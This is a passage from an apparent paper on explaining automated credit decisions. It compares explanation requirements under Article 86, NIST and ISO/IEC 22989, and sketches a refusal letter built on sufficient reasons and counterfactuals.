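| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The main reasons, with an account of what the loan officer did | An explanation of the model alone |
| NIST | Outputs or processes | An accurate, understandable reason from a system used within its limits | A plausible but false reason |
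| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important influences on a result | "High debt and no guarantor" | A justification of the lender's policy |

One short letter could meet most of these requirements. It might say that the model used the applicant's employment, debt and guarantor records, and recommended refusal because she had high debt and no guarantor. It could add that a loan officer followed the recommendation, and that the model would have recommended approval if she had had low debt or a guarantor, with everything else unchanged. The reason for the refusal is a sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, and the two changes that would have led to approval are counterfactuals. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals have exact definitions, so the lender can check both against the model before sending the letter, but it would have to ask the loan officer about the rest.
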